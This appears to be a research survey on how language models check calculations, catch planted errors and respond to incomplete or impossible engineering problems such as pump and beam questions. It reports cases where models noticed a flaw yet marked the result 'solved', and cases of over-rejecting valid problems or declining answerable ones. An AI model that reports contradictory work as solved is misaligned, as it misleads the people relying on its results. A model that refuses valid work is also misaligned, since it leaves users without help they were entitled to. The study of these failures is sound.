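| Wrong results among those 92 | 2 (2%) | 72 (78%) |

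Both solvers have a confirmatory share of 92%, within the range that Long and colleagues reported. The share can't distinguish between them, even though one solver's passed checks are strong evidence that its results are correct and the other's are almost no evidence.

Rare corrections can also matter more than their frequency suggests. In Kang and colleagues' data, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 81.2% at the first answer to 84.7% at the end, a net reduction in errors of nearly a fifth. Long and colleagues' experiments on three of their models show that many rechecks were dispensable but some were not. Whenever a small classifier detected the start of a recheck, a program inserted an instruction to move on. Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points on average, and the working became 11% to 13% shorter. When the program suppressed only rechecks that resembled earlier unhelpful ones, average accuracy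 changed by between −0.9 and +0.6 points.

Solvers should check most where errors are most likely. The four models did not clearly do this, since the share of reflective steps was highest on MATH500. Training may change this. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained two small models only to state how confident they were in their answers. In one of them, Llama-3.2-3B, the share of responses containing a self-check rose from under 1.5% to 20%, and the checks were concentrated where the model's confidence was low. These shares, counted by GPT-4.1, measure how often checks appeared, not how well they worked.

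### Tests that plant an error

Researchers need to know where the errors are to measure how many a check catches. Naturally occurring errors are hard to control, so researchers often insert their own. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) did this to test human checkers. Each altered solution contained one error, verified by hand, and participants had to locate it before naming its type. Requiring the location keeps participants from earning credit just by being suspicious of everything.

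The heater solution could serve as such a test for a model. One copy would contain the plus sign and another would be correct, and the model would have to continue from each. There are three things to measure:

- detection: the model identifies the wrong sign
- correct repair: it replaces 3.05 hours with 4.14
- damage: it changes the correct copy's 4.14 hours to something wrong

A model that detects an error may still fail to repair it, because it can find the sign error and then make a new mistake. The test also needs a correct copy of the solution, since a model that rejected every solution would detect every planted error.

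Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, used planted errors to separate two reasons for missing a mistake: the model may be unable to recognise it, or able but not do so in its own work. The benchmark presents the same error in two places, once in the user's message and once in the model's own partly written response. It has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school arithmetic problems with planted reasoning errors, and 448 problems with errors from real model solutions. Tsui defined the blind spot as

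1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without long working. Llama-3.1-8B's was 97% on the arithmetic problems, meaning it recovered from an error in its own text only 3% as often as from one in the user's. Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models evidently were able to correct their own errors. Reasoning models had a small or negative blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for instance, reached the right arithmetic answer 91.6% of the time when the error was its own and 88.9% when it was the user's.

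Tsui acknowledges that the 64.5% doesn't estimate how often models miss their mistakes in ordinary use. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own real errors when these were presented as the user's. Planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. The benchmark also measures whether models recover from errors, but not whether they change correct answers to wrong ones.

### When a second look does harm

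*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study, mainly found that models became less accurate when prompted to review their answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Earlier work had reported gains, but it used the answer key to stop the model from revising correct answers. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%.

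Later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on reading comprehension, school arithmetic and causal inference, which gave 82 combinations of model and task. A second pass lowered accuracy in 39 of them. The change in accuracy follows from three quantities:

change = (1 − A) × repair rate − A × damage rate.

A is the initial accuracy, the repair rate is the share of wrong answers that the second pass corrects, and the damage rate is the share of correct answers that it makes wrong. Three of Zhang's cases show why all of these measures are needed.

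| Model and task | Initial accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |

The first two models corrected the same share of their errors. The second changed a far smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it had many more correct answers to begin with. A benchmark that reported only the change in accuracy would rank the first model highest at checking, even though that model changed nearly one in five of its correct answers to wrong ones.

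Whether a second pass helps also depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) includes a logic task in which a model must find true or false values that satisfy a formula. These values are hard to find but easy to check by substituting them back. On this task, a second pass raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of all its answers from right to wrong. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. The study included no engineering problems, but by analogy, a second pass should help most with results that are easy to check by substitution, such as a chosen beam's sag, and least with judgements such as whether a simplification is acceptable.

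A scoring program can record a correction even though the model's result never changed. This happens when the program can't parse the first answer because of its formatting but can parse the second. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that formatting accounted for most of the apparent effect of self-correction in models of up to about 12 billion parameters.

### The visible answer or the reasoning

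Nearly all these measurements rely on the model's working, but many services show users only a summary of it or nothing. A rubric's designer therefore has to decide which text to score. A model might run the energy balance in its hidden working, correct the sign and report 4.14 hours without mentioning the check. A rubric that scores only the visible answer would give it no credit for checking, even though the check caught the error.

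A model's written working isn't a dependable record of how it reached its answer, so scoring the working can mislead. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic slips such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the working of four open models. Three DeepSeek-R1 models left the working wrong but gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of the school arithmetic cases, and explicitly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected the error in its working in 42.7% of the cases. A grader who read only the DeepSeek models' working would conclude that they had failed, even though most of their final answers were right. Without planted errors, right answers followed wrong working in less than 2% of cases, so this mismatch may be largely a product of the test.

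In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) counted a correction only when a model named the wrong claim and rejected it. By that standard, Llama-3.3-70B corrected none of the arithmetic errors planted in its own reasoning. When the same claim also appeared as an entry in a stored memory, it corrected 86.7%. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error, so adding the memory entry affected what they disclosed more than whether they were right. Each condition had only 30 problems.

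A grader who reads the working may still be swayed by the final answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests whether model judges are swayed in this way, using five versions of each of 720 solutions. One version is unaltered. Two have damaged reasoning but keep the correct final answer, so a judge can reject them only by assessing the reasoning. The fourth has sound reasoning but a wrong final answer. In the fifth, the same wrong number replaces the correct one throughout, which shows whether the judge rewards consistency alone.

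The choice should depend on what the score is for. A developer who wants to know whether checking improves a model's results can plant errors and measure how much checking repairs and how much it damages, with the model's working as supporting evidence. For an engineer who has to rely on the answer, only checks shown in the text count, but they can be short. For the heater, it would be enough to write that 3 kW for 4.14 hours supplies 44,700 kJ, of which 37,600 kJ heats the water and 7,100 kJ is lost from the tank. Unlike "I have verified this result", this gives the reader a calculation they can repeat in a minute.

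## Incomplete problems and the right response to them

Checking a calculation can't supply a fact that the question left out, and questions can also be flawed in other ways. The five questions below are all about a pump. The "total head" is everything the pump has to overcome, including the height of the lift and friction in the pipes, expressed as the height of an equivalent column of water.

| Kind of problem | Example | What is wrong |
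|---|---|---|
| Missing data | A pump must deliver 20 litres of water a second against a total head of 15 m. What size of motor does it need? | The question omits the pump's efficiency |
| Ambiguous wording | A pump takes 20 litres of water a second from an open tank and raises it to a pressure of 3 bar. How much power does the water gain? | The 3 bar could be the pressure above atmospheric or the pressure above a vacuum |
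| Contradictory data | A full pipe of 100 mm bore carries 20 litres of water a second at 1.5 m/s. How much pressure does friction use up in 50 m? | In a pipe of that bore, 20 litres a second means 2.5 m/s |
| Impossible state | A pump delivers 20 litres of water a second against a total head of 15 m, and its motor supplies 2.5 kW. What is the pump's efficiency? | The water gains 2.9 kW, more than the motor supplies |
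| Misconceived question | A pump at ground level can't draw water from a well in which the water lies 12 m down. How much more powerful should the pump be? | Atmospheric pressure can push water only about 10 m up a suction pipe, so more power won't help |

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) separates missing data from ambiguous wording, which are easy to confuse, by the stage at which the problem arises. Ambiguity arises when the solver turns the words into equations, because the words allow several sets of equations, each with its own answer. In the pump example, the water gains 6 kW if the 3 bar is measured from atmospheric pressure and 4 kW if it is measured from a vacuum. When data are missing, the equations are clear but do not determine the answer.

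Ambiguity is harder to notice, because each reading leads to a calculation that looks complete. Bralin and Rebello (2025), in *AI Reasoning Models for Problem Solving in Physics*, give an example from a standard textbook. Air at a "gauge pressure" of 103.0 kPa, meaning the pressure above atmospheric, expands to "a pressure of 101.3 kPa". OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the problem five times. In four attempts it treated 101.3 kPa as the actual pressure and reached the textbook's answer, 5.6 kJ of work. In the fifth it treated 101.3 kPa as another gauge pressure and got less than 2 J. Bralin and Rebello counted the problem as unsolved, but noted that the wording might have caused the inconsistency.

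A flawed problem contains contradictory data or describes an impossible state. The pipe question in effect gives two different values for the water's speed, either of which would be possible alone. The efficiency question gives each quantity once, and the conflict between them is apparent only from conservation of energy. A misconceived question may be complete and consistent, but answering it as asked does not help the person who asked.

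Researchers draw these lines in different places. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026), in *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, call a question underspecified whenever its interpretation depends on context that the reader lacks. This includes ambiguous names and unstated standards, such as what makes a watch "best". By this broad definition, a model used as a classifier flagged 16% to 53% of the questions in four widely used general question-answering benchmarks. These shares are rough, because the classifier was right on only 77% of a set of expert-checked questions. When another model rewrote the flagged questions to remove the uncertainty, scores rose in seven of eight comparisons, including from 37% to 57% for GPT-4o on one benchmark. The rewriting model had access to the official answers, so these gains are upper limits, but they suggest that models sometimes lose marks for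 a reasonable reading of a badly worded question.

### Five ways to respond

The power that the motor must supply in the first pump question is

P = ρgQH/η,

where ρ is the density of water, g is the acceleration due to gravity, Q is the flow, H is the head and η is the missing efficiency. The known quantities give 1,000 × 9.81 × 0.02 × 15 = 2,943 W, or 2.94 kW. A model could respond in five ways:

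- ask: "What is the pump's efficiency at this flow?"
- assume and say so: "I take the efficiency as 70%, so the motor must supply 4.2 kW."
- give a function of the unknown: "The motor must supply 2.94/η kW."
- give a range: "For efficiencies from 60% to 80%, the motor must supply between 3.7 and 4.9 kW."
- decline: "I can't size the motor without the pump's efficiency."

Manufacturers sell motors in standard sizes, including 4 and 5.5 kW. The missing efficiency affects which size to buy, because a 4 kW motor is enough at 80% but not at 70%. A buyer who doesn't mind a slightly oversized motor can still choose using the range, since 5.5 kW covers all of it. When no single choice suits the whole range, the reader can see that somebody has to find out the missing fact. The range also depends on the assumption that the efficiency is between 60% and 80%.

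An answer written as a function of the missing value is convenient for someone comparing several pumps, who can substitute each pump's efficiency, but it becomes unwieldy with three or four unknowns. Declining to answer is the least useful response to missing data, although a refusal that names the missing fact is almost the same as asking for it.

Flawed problems need different treatment. Assuming a value won't fix the efficiency question, because the formula gives 118%. The model should reply that the figures can't all be right and ask which one is wrong. For the pipe, it could also calculate the friction for both speeds and let the reader choose. For the well, a good answer explains why a stronger pump at ground level won't work and suggests lowering a pump into the water.

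A model can answer using a stated assumption and also ask for the missing value. For example, it might write "I take the efficiency as 70%, so you need a 5.5 kW motor; if you have the pump's data sheet, tell me the real figure", which gives the user something to work with.

### When asking is worth the cost

Whether to ask depends on what the question costs and what a wrong assumption would cost. Let p be the probability that the assumption is wrong, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of asking. If asking reliably gets the right value, a model should ask when

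pL > C.

Suppose asking takes an hour and a wrong assumption would mean 20 hours of rework. If the assumption has a 30% chance of being wrong, the expected rework from proceeding without asking is 0.3 × 20 = 6 hours, much more than the hour it takes to ask. If the chance is 2%, the expected rework is 0.4 hours, so asking takes more time than it saves. The expected rework equals the time spent asking when the chance is 5%.

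Even an unlikely error is worth asking about when the loss would be large. A 2% chance of losing 1,000 hours because the pump house was built around the wrong motor is an expected loss of 20 hours. The user may also not know the answer. If only half of such questions get a useful reply, asking in the 30% case saves an expected 3 hours instead of 6, which is still more than the hour it takes to ask.

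These figures treat the assumption as silent. If the answer states it, the reader may notice that it is wrong before anyone acts on it. Let q be the probability that the reader catches a wrong assumption, and r the cost of correcting it at that point. The expected loss becomes

p[(1 − q)L + qr].

With p at 30%, q at 80% and r at one hour, the expected loss is 0.3 × (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1) = 1.44 hours. Stating the assumption in one sentence of the answer has cut the expected loss by about three-quarters. Asking still has a slightly lower expected loss, but if the reader would catch 90% of wrong assumptions, the loss from proceeding falls to 0.87 hours and proceeding is better.

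The benefit therefore depends heavily on the reader. A pump engineer would notice at once that an assumed efficiency of 95% is unusually high. For a student who doesn't know what is normal, or a manager who reads only the last line, q may be close to zero and the expected loss close to the original 6 hours.

A model can rarely estimate any of these quantities well. The rule is still useful to a benchmark's designer, who can write the consequences of asking and of proceeding into the problem and then judge whether the model's choice was reasonable.

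### What developers say their models should do

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as "our formal framework for model behavior". One of the Model Spec's guidelines, listed in the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, is "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." OpenAI says users and developers can override most such guidelines. The October 2025 version gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and a model that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the model should consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and ask as appropriate. This is close to the idea of a consequential assumption.

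Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describes being helpful partly as treating users "like intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". It also tells Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Sizing a bigger pump for the 12 m well, for example, would be interpreting the request too literally.

Both documents let the model judge whether to ask or proceed. One argument for asking is that the user often has the missing fact to hand and left it out only because they didn't know it mattered. Answering takes them a few seconds, whereas a wrong motor size may end up in a drawing, an order and a cable calculation before anyone questions it.

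On the other hand, the user may not have chosen a pump yet, so there is no efficiency to give, and they want a rough motor size to help with the choice. Or they may have left the model working overnight, and will be annoyed to find a question in the morning instead of results. If a model asks about every gap, including the water temperature, users also learn to ignore its questions. An answer with a stated assumption avoids these problems and shows the user what the missing fact would change. Agents that write software face the same choice when a request leaves out a requirement.

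If a calculation is short and a competent reader will look at it right away, the model should usually state an assumption and proceed. Asking first makes more sense when the work is long, the action is hard to undo, or nobody will read the assumption.

### An early test with missing data

In *Examining the Potential and Pitfalls of ChatGPT in Science and Engineering Problem-Solving*, Wang, Burkholder and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, 40 homework problems from an engineering physics course. It solved 10 of the 16 problems that supplied all the data, but only 2 of the 24 that did not. It pointed out missing information in two of those 24. When it did, the researchers told it to make reasonable assumptions and continue.

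Wang and colleagues attributed only 8 of ChatGPT's 28 wrong answers to poor assumptions about missing data. They attributed 14 to a wrong picture of the physical situation, such as leaving out the weight of the concrete slab under a tower, and 6 to calculation errors. Bralin and Rebello later summarised the result more simply, as a failure to make reasonable assumptions and estimates. The complete and incomplete problems were also different problems, so the incomplete ones may have been harder for reasons other than the missing data.

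In one of the incomplete problems, a sea duck floats with about 20% of its body under salt water, and the task is to find how thick a layer of crude oil would drown it. ChatGPT listed the duck's density among the missing facts, although it can be calculated from the information given. A floating body that is one-fifth submerged has one-fifth of the water's density, or about 205 kg/m³. When told to estimate, ChatGPT chose a density of 950 kg/m³, which would put 93% of the duck under water.

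In another problem, a driver has left a coffee cup on the roof of the car and must brake from 10 mph gently enough to keep it there. ChatGPT in effect assumed a friction coefficient of 1, when 0.4 to 0.6 would be typical, so its stopping time was too short, but it warned that the time "could be much longer if the friction is weaker than assumed". Wang and colleagues acknowledged the warning but gave it no credit because they scored the final answer.

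The result is weak evidence of how current models perform. By 2025, Bralin and Rebello had found that o3-mini answered 384 of 408 textbook problems correctly on all five attempts. But those problems were meant to be complete, so the improvement doesn't show that models had become better at handling missing data.

### Removing one fact to fix the right question

A cleaner test starts with a complete problem and removes one fact, so that the researchers know exactly what is missing. In *QuestBench*, each problem consists of a set of variables, the equations or rules that connect them, the values already known and a target to find. A variable counts as known if the problem states its value or if the solver can work it out from the rest, as with the density of the duck. The problem is underspecified if the target is not known in this sense. A missing variable x is the right thing to ask about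 if

equations and known values + the value of x ⟹ the target is known.

Suppose the pump question gives the flow and the efficiency but not the head. The model should ask for the head. Asking for the flow is wrong because the problem states it, and asking for the pipe's colour is wrong because it wouldn't determine the power. The correct question follows from the equations, so no grader has to judge whether a question is sensible. A problem can have more than one correct question. If it gave the pipe's bore but not the flow, the model could ask for either the flow or the speed of the water, because the flow is the speed multiplied by the pipe's cross-sectional area.

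Li, Kim and Wang built incomplete problems from school arithmetic, logic puzzles and a planning task in which the solver stacks blocks. The model had to pick the right question from a list that included "No questions needed". In tests that ended in March 2025, OpenAI's o1-preview was right on 98% of the arithmetic problems written as equations and 91% of those written in words. It was right on only 50% of the logic problems and 42% of the planning problems, and no other model scored above 50% on either.

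Models that could solve a problem could not always tell what was missing from an incomplete version of it. When Li, Kim and Wang kept only the logic puzzles that a model could solve when complete, its accuracy at choosing which question to ask changed by at most about one percentage point.

A pump calculation is much like the arithmetic problems, with a few equations solved one after another. A cooling system in which every temperature affects every flow may be closer to the logic puzzles, but *QuestBench* has no engineering problems that could confirm this. The list of options makes the task easier than real work, because the model can see from it that a fact may be missing.

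### When several facts are missing

Engineering requests often lack more than one fact. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends *QuestBench* to problems with up to four missing variables, all of which are needed for a solution. A model asks about one variable at a time, receives its value, and then decides whether to ask again or answer. The collection, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. The models tested include GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

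The models nearly always detected that something was missing, classing only 0.6% of incomplete logic problems as complete. But when two variables were needed, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model named the full set of missing variables on more than 40% of the problems that lacked two, or 20% of those that lacked three. Telling the models how many variables to look for helped only a little.

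In interactive use, the models often stopped asking questions too soon. When a model's first question missed the necessary variables but its second found one, the model went on to collect enough information almost as often as when its first question was right. The difference was within five percentage points for 12 of 14 models.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues score accuracy separately from what they call final sufficiency, which is whether the information the model collected determines the answer. For example, if a pump question omits both the head and the efficiency, a model might ask for the head, silently assume 70% efficiency and happen to be right. Its answer would be scored as correct even though it hadn't asked for everything it needed. In an earlier medical benchmark, a model with 30 billion parameters answered roughly 60% to 70% of cases correctly before asking anything.

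In problems based on clinical guidelines, where one finding determines which test makes sense next, models that asked questions in the wrong order gave less accurate final answers even when they eventually collected all the information. Diagnosing a faulty machine has a similar structure, so a benchmark for it should probably score the order of questions too.

### Unaware, Assume or Ask

The models in these tests had been told that they could ask questions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) examined what models do when nobody has mentioned that the request might be incomplete. It tested three deep research agents, which are models that search for documents, read them and write a long report. The evidence comes from literature research, not engineering calculation.

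To find out what people leave out, the researchers collected 176 pairs of first and final queries from three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction. The first versions most often lacked limits on scope, precise technical terms or preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then had a model remove these details, separately and together, from the questions in three existing benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. They sorted the agents' responses into three categories:

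- Unaware: the agent answers without recognising that anything is missing
- Assume: it recognises the gap, states one or more assumptions and answers
- Ask: it holds back its answer and asks the user

The rates when all three kinds of detail were missing were as follows.

| Agent | Benchmark | Unaware | Assume | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 87.2% | 12.6% | 0.2% |
| DR Tulu-8B | ScholarQA-Bench | 86.1% | 12.9% | 1.0% |
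| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 48.0% | 51.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 74.3% | 7.6% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ScholarQA-Bench | 73.1% | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 54.7% | 32.6% | 12.6% |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 92.8% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Tongyi-DR | ScholarQA-Bench | 84.0% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 80.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% |

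When only one kind of detail was missing, no agent asked for clarification in more than 9.5% of its responses on any benchmark. GPT-5.4 mini classified the responses, and its labels agreed with human labels on a sample of 192 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92.

Removing all the details lowered scores for how well the reports met the original request by 26% to 65%. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so someone who checked only the references would miss the problem. For example, one question was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the words that mentioned the operation, the report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved.

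In three of the four conditions, responses in the Assume category lost more quality than those in the Unaware category. This doesn't show that stating an assumption makes an answer worse, because the agents determined which responses fell into each category. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have recognised the gap mainly when it was serious and guessed well when it was mild. A fair comparison would give an agent the same incomplete question many times and, in half of the attempts, instruct it to state its assumptions.

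The study also could not measure the main benefit of disclosure, which is that a reader can see a wrong assumption and correct it. It scored each report against the full original request and included no such reader, so q in the decision rule was zero.

### Contradictory premises

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, tested flawed mathematics problems rather than incomplete ones. They made three versions of each of 1,200 base problems: the sound original, a flawed copy, and the same flawed copy with an instruction to check the premises. In some flawed copies, a new statement contradicts a given fact. In others, it contradicts something that follows from several facts together. The rest contain a mistake in a partly worked solution, which makes them closer to a test of checking.

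Without an instruction to look for flaws, the 15 models reported the flaw in 4.0% to 40.5% of cases. With the instruction, they reported it in 53.5% to 77.9%. o4-mini changed the most, from 4.0% to 74.2%. Most of the models could evidently find many of these flaws but did not report them unless told to look. Direct contradictions were the easiest flaws to catch, and mistakes inside a worked solution were the hardest.

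The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are probably out of date. The design also has a weakness that matters for any later version. The researchers added the instruction only to flawed problems, so they couldn't tell whether it also caused false alarms, where a model rejects a valid problem or reports a gap in a complete one. Yang's tests with impossible mechanics problems avoid this weakness by pairing each one with a possible version.

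### Misconceived questions

People often ask about something they wrongly believe will achieve their goal. Programmers call this the XY problem. *XYBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2026, has 8,115 questions of this kind about programming and everyday tasks, including home repair. In one example, a person asks for a more powerful vacuum cleaner when the hose of the old one may be blocked.

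On questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mentioned a solution to the underlying problem in 59% to 71% of their answers, compared with 67% of the highest-rated human answers. But that solution was the main focus of only 35% to 41% of the models' answers, versus 55% of the human ones. A model judge classified the answers, and it agreed with human reviewers about an answer's focus only 74% to 80% of the time, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

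In *XYBench* (2026), models choosing between two answers picked the better one, which focused on the underlying goal, 71% to 84% of the time. When the Stack Overflow questions included an instruction to correct any misconception, the models steered users away from the mistaken approach more often, by 10 to 22 percentage points, but the main focus of their answers changed little.

When Ai2 built the benchmark, it removed questions that needed only a direct answer. A model that challenged every request could therefore score well, even though an engineer with a good reason for wanting a bigger pump would have to defend that choice before getting help.

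## Noticing a flaw and reporting it are different things

A model can find a contradiction in a problem and still give a final answer that ignores it. For the pump whose water gains more power than its motor supplies, a model might write halfway through its working that the figures can't all be right, and then finish with "efficiency: 118%". Someone who reads the whole reply will see the warning, but a program that copies only the final figure into a spreadsheet will omit it.

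In October 2026, Yang and Jun Wang measured separately whether models notice a flaw and whether they report it. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a flawed version, which differs in one value or premise and describes something that can't exist.

### Thirty problems and their impossible twins

The pairs cover five types of problem, with six pairs of each. The flawed twins contain:

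- a two-span steel beam with a load greater than the one that makes it collapse
- a beam resting on the ground, with a gauge reading that contradicts the beam's movement
- a curved strip that should snap from one shape to another but is too flat to snap
- a turbine disk spinning faster than the speed at which it bursts
- a disk fitted tightly on a shaft, described as still tight after a test that loosens it

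Most of these types are in the set because Sonnet 5 failed trial versions of them, so the selection partly explains that model's low scores.

Two programs solved each problem by different methods, and the researchers kept the problem only if every numerical answer agreed to within one part in a million. For three of the five types, they also ran 62 checks with OpenSees, a structural analysis program from earthquake engineering. These checks confirmed every flaw in those types. The overloaded beams, for example, collapsed before reaching the stated load.

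Two programs can still share an assumption, as happened in a later study by the same researchers, *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*. Each beam had a stronger section on one side of the middle support than on the other. The problem text did not specify which section's strength applies at the support, and both programs used the weaker section's strength, as standard theory requires. With the stronger section's strength, 14 of the 20 overloaded beams in the main set could carry their loads. The researchers then added the rule to the text and stated that the data were exact. Opus 5 rejected 5 of the 20 beams with the clearer text and none with the original, so the unclear wording explains few of its misses.

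Each reply in the original study had to end with a block of structured data containing the answers and a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt did not warn that a problem might be impossible. A reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or if it left out a required answer. A program applied this rule without a model judge.

### A gauge reading that can't be right

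One pair has a steel beam 7.8 m long lying on ground that can push it up but can't hold it down. The beam carries 130 kN at 3.7 m from its left end and 510 kN at 6.2 m. Together the loads act at

(130 × 3.7 + 510 × 6.2) / 640 = 5.7 m

from the left end, which is 1.8 m right of the middle. A rigid beam on evenly springy ground lifts at one end when its load is more than a sixth of its length off centre, here 1.3 m, so the left end should rise. The real beam also bends. The full calculation shows that the left 2.15 m is clear of the ground and the end is 3.49 mm up.

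Both versions contain the same five questions, including how much of the beam touches the ground. The only difference is the reading of a gauge at the left end, which is 3.49 mm upward in the valid version and 2.84 mm downward in the flawed one. Four models each handled the flawed version differently.

| Model | What it did with the gauge reading | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | Calculated that the end rises about 3.49 mm, pointed out the contradiction and gave no answers | Cannot solve |
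| Fable 5.1 | Wrote that the reading "is inconsistent with" the stated model of the ground, then answered for a raised end | Solved |
| Sonnet 5 | Wrote that the reading "directly confirms the left end remains in contact", then answered for full contact | Solved |
| Haiku 4.5 | Accepted the reading and built its answer on it | Solved |

### Solving and rejecting

Besides the pairs, the models attempted 25 other valid problems of the same five types. The table shows how nine of the 14 did.

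| Model | Other problems solved (of 25) | Flawed twins rejected (of 30) | Valid twins rejected (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 14 |

Models that solve more problems generally reject more flawed ones too. Across all 14 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.70, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The rankings differ in the middle of the table, where GPT-5.5 solved fewer problems than Opus 4.8 but rejected four times as many flawed twins.

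A model's reasons for rejecting a problem also matter. The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected more valid twins than flawed ones, and each time it cited only the difficulty of calculating by hand. The other 13 models made 279 correct rejections in total and named the flaw in 275 of them.

Models were no better at rejecting flawed problems when the problems were easier. On standard problems about a single topic, 11 of 13 models solved at least 45 of 52, but those 11 rejected between 5 and 18 of 20 flawed versions. The same models did far better when Yang and Wang asked them to find a wrong step in a worked solution. Opus 4.8 found the error in all 21 solutions but rejected only 6 of the 20 flawed problems. Models can evidently find errors when asked to and still fail to question a flawed problem presented as a routine job.

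A similar split appears outside engineering. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares models trained to reason at length with related models without that training. The reasoning models were worse at declining unanswerable questions, relative to how well they answered answerable ones.

### What happened in the missed cases

Yang and Wang sorted the misses into three classes:

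- noted: the reply states the flaw but still has the status "solved"
- misjudged: the reply contains a check that should reveal the flaw but draws the wrong conclusion from it
- unexamined: the reply neither checks for the flaw nor mentions it

In the gauge example, Fable 5.1's reply counts as "noted", Sonnet 5's as "misjudged" and Haiku 4.5's as "unexamined". Two language models sorted 232 misses without seeing which model had written each reply, and their labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89. No human checked the labels, and the researchers reduced the original four classes to three after seeing where the raters disagreed.

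The models missed flaws in different ways. Haiku 4.5 left the flaw unexamined in 21 of its 30 flawed problems, and Sonnet 5 misjudged it in 14. Of the 23 flaws Opus 4.8 missed, it noted 8 but did not report them, misjudged 6 and left 9 unexamined. A prompt to check the data might help with unexamined flaws, but it would do little for a model that already checks and gets the mechanics wrong.

Three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, were counted as missing the flaw in only 12 of 90 replies, and all 12 stated it. In 11 of them, the model answered a possible version of the problem instead but still reported the original as "solved". Eight of these set the gauge reading aside and answered for the stated loads and ground, two loaded an overloaded beam only up to its collapse load, and one treated a supposedly tight disk as loose. The twelfth reply gave a bending moment that fits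 no possible state of the beam.

Counting every reply that named the flaw, whatever the reply's status, raises Opus 5's score from 23 to 30 out of 30 and Opus 4.8's from 7 to 15, but lowers gpt-oss-120b's from 10 to 0.

These counts cover only the models' visible replies. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) instead measures recognition from the working. A model judge reads the question and the working, but not the final answer, and looks for an explicit statement that something missing or inconsistent prevents a unique answer. Hesitation doesn't count, but a model that states the problem and then guesses still gets credit for recognition.

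### A failure or a useful repair

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) treats noticing that information is missing and answering anyway as a failure. To prevent it, the paper proposes making the model first decide whether the question has a supported answer, and stop if it doesn't. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes such failures as answers to a different question from the one the user asked. That description fits the gauge replies well, since the models answered a question about a beam with no gauge.

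But an engineer might find Fable 5.1's answer useful. It gave the correct solution for the stated loads and ground, along with a reason to check the gauge. GPT-6-Astra's rejection gave the same warning but left the engineer to do the calculation. The case for repair is stronger for the overloaded beam, because most of the questions about it don't depend on the impossible load, and rejecting the whole problem loses the answers to those questions too.

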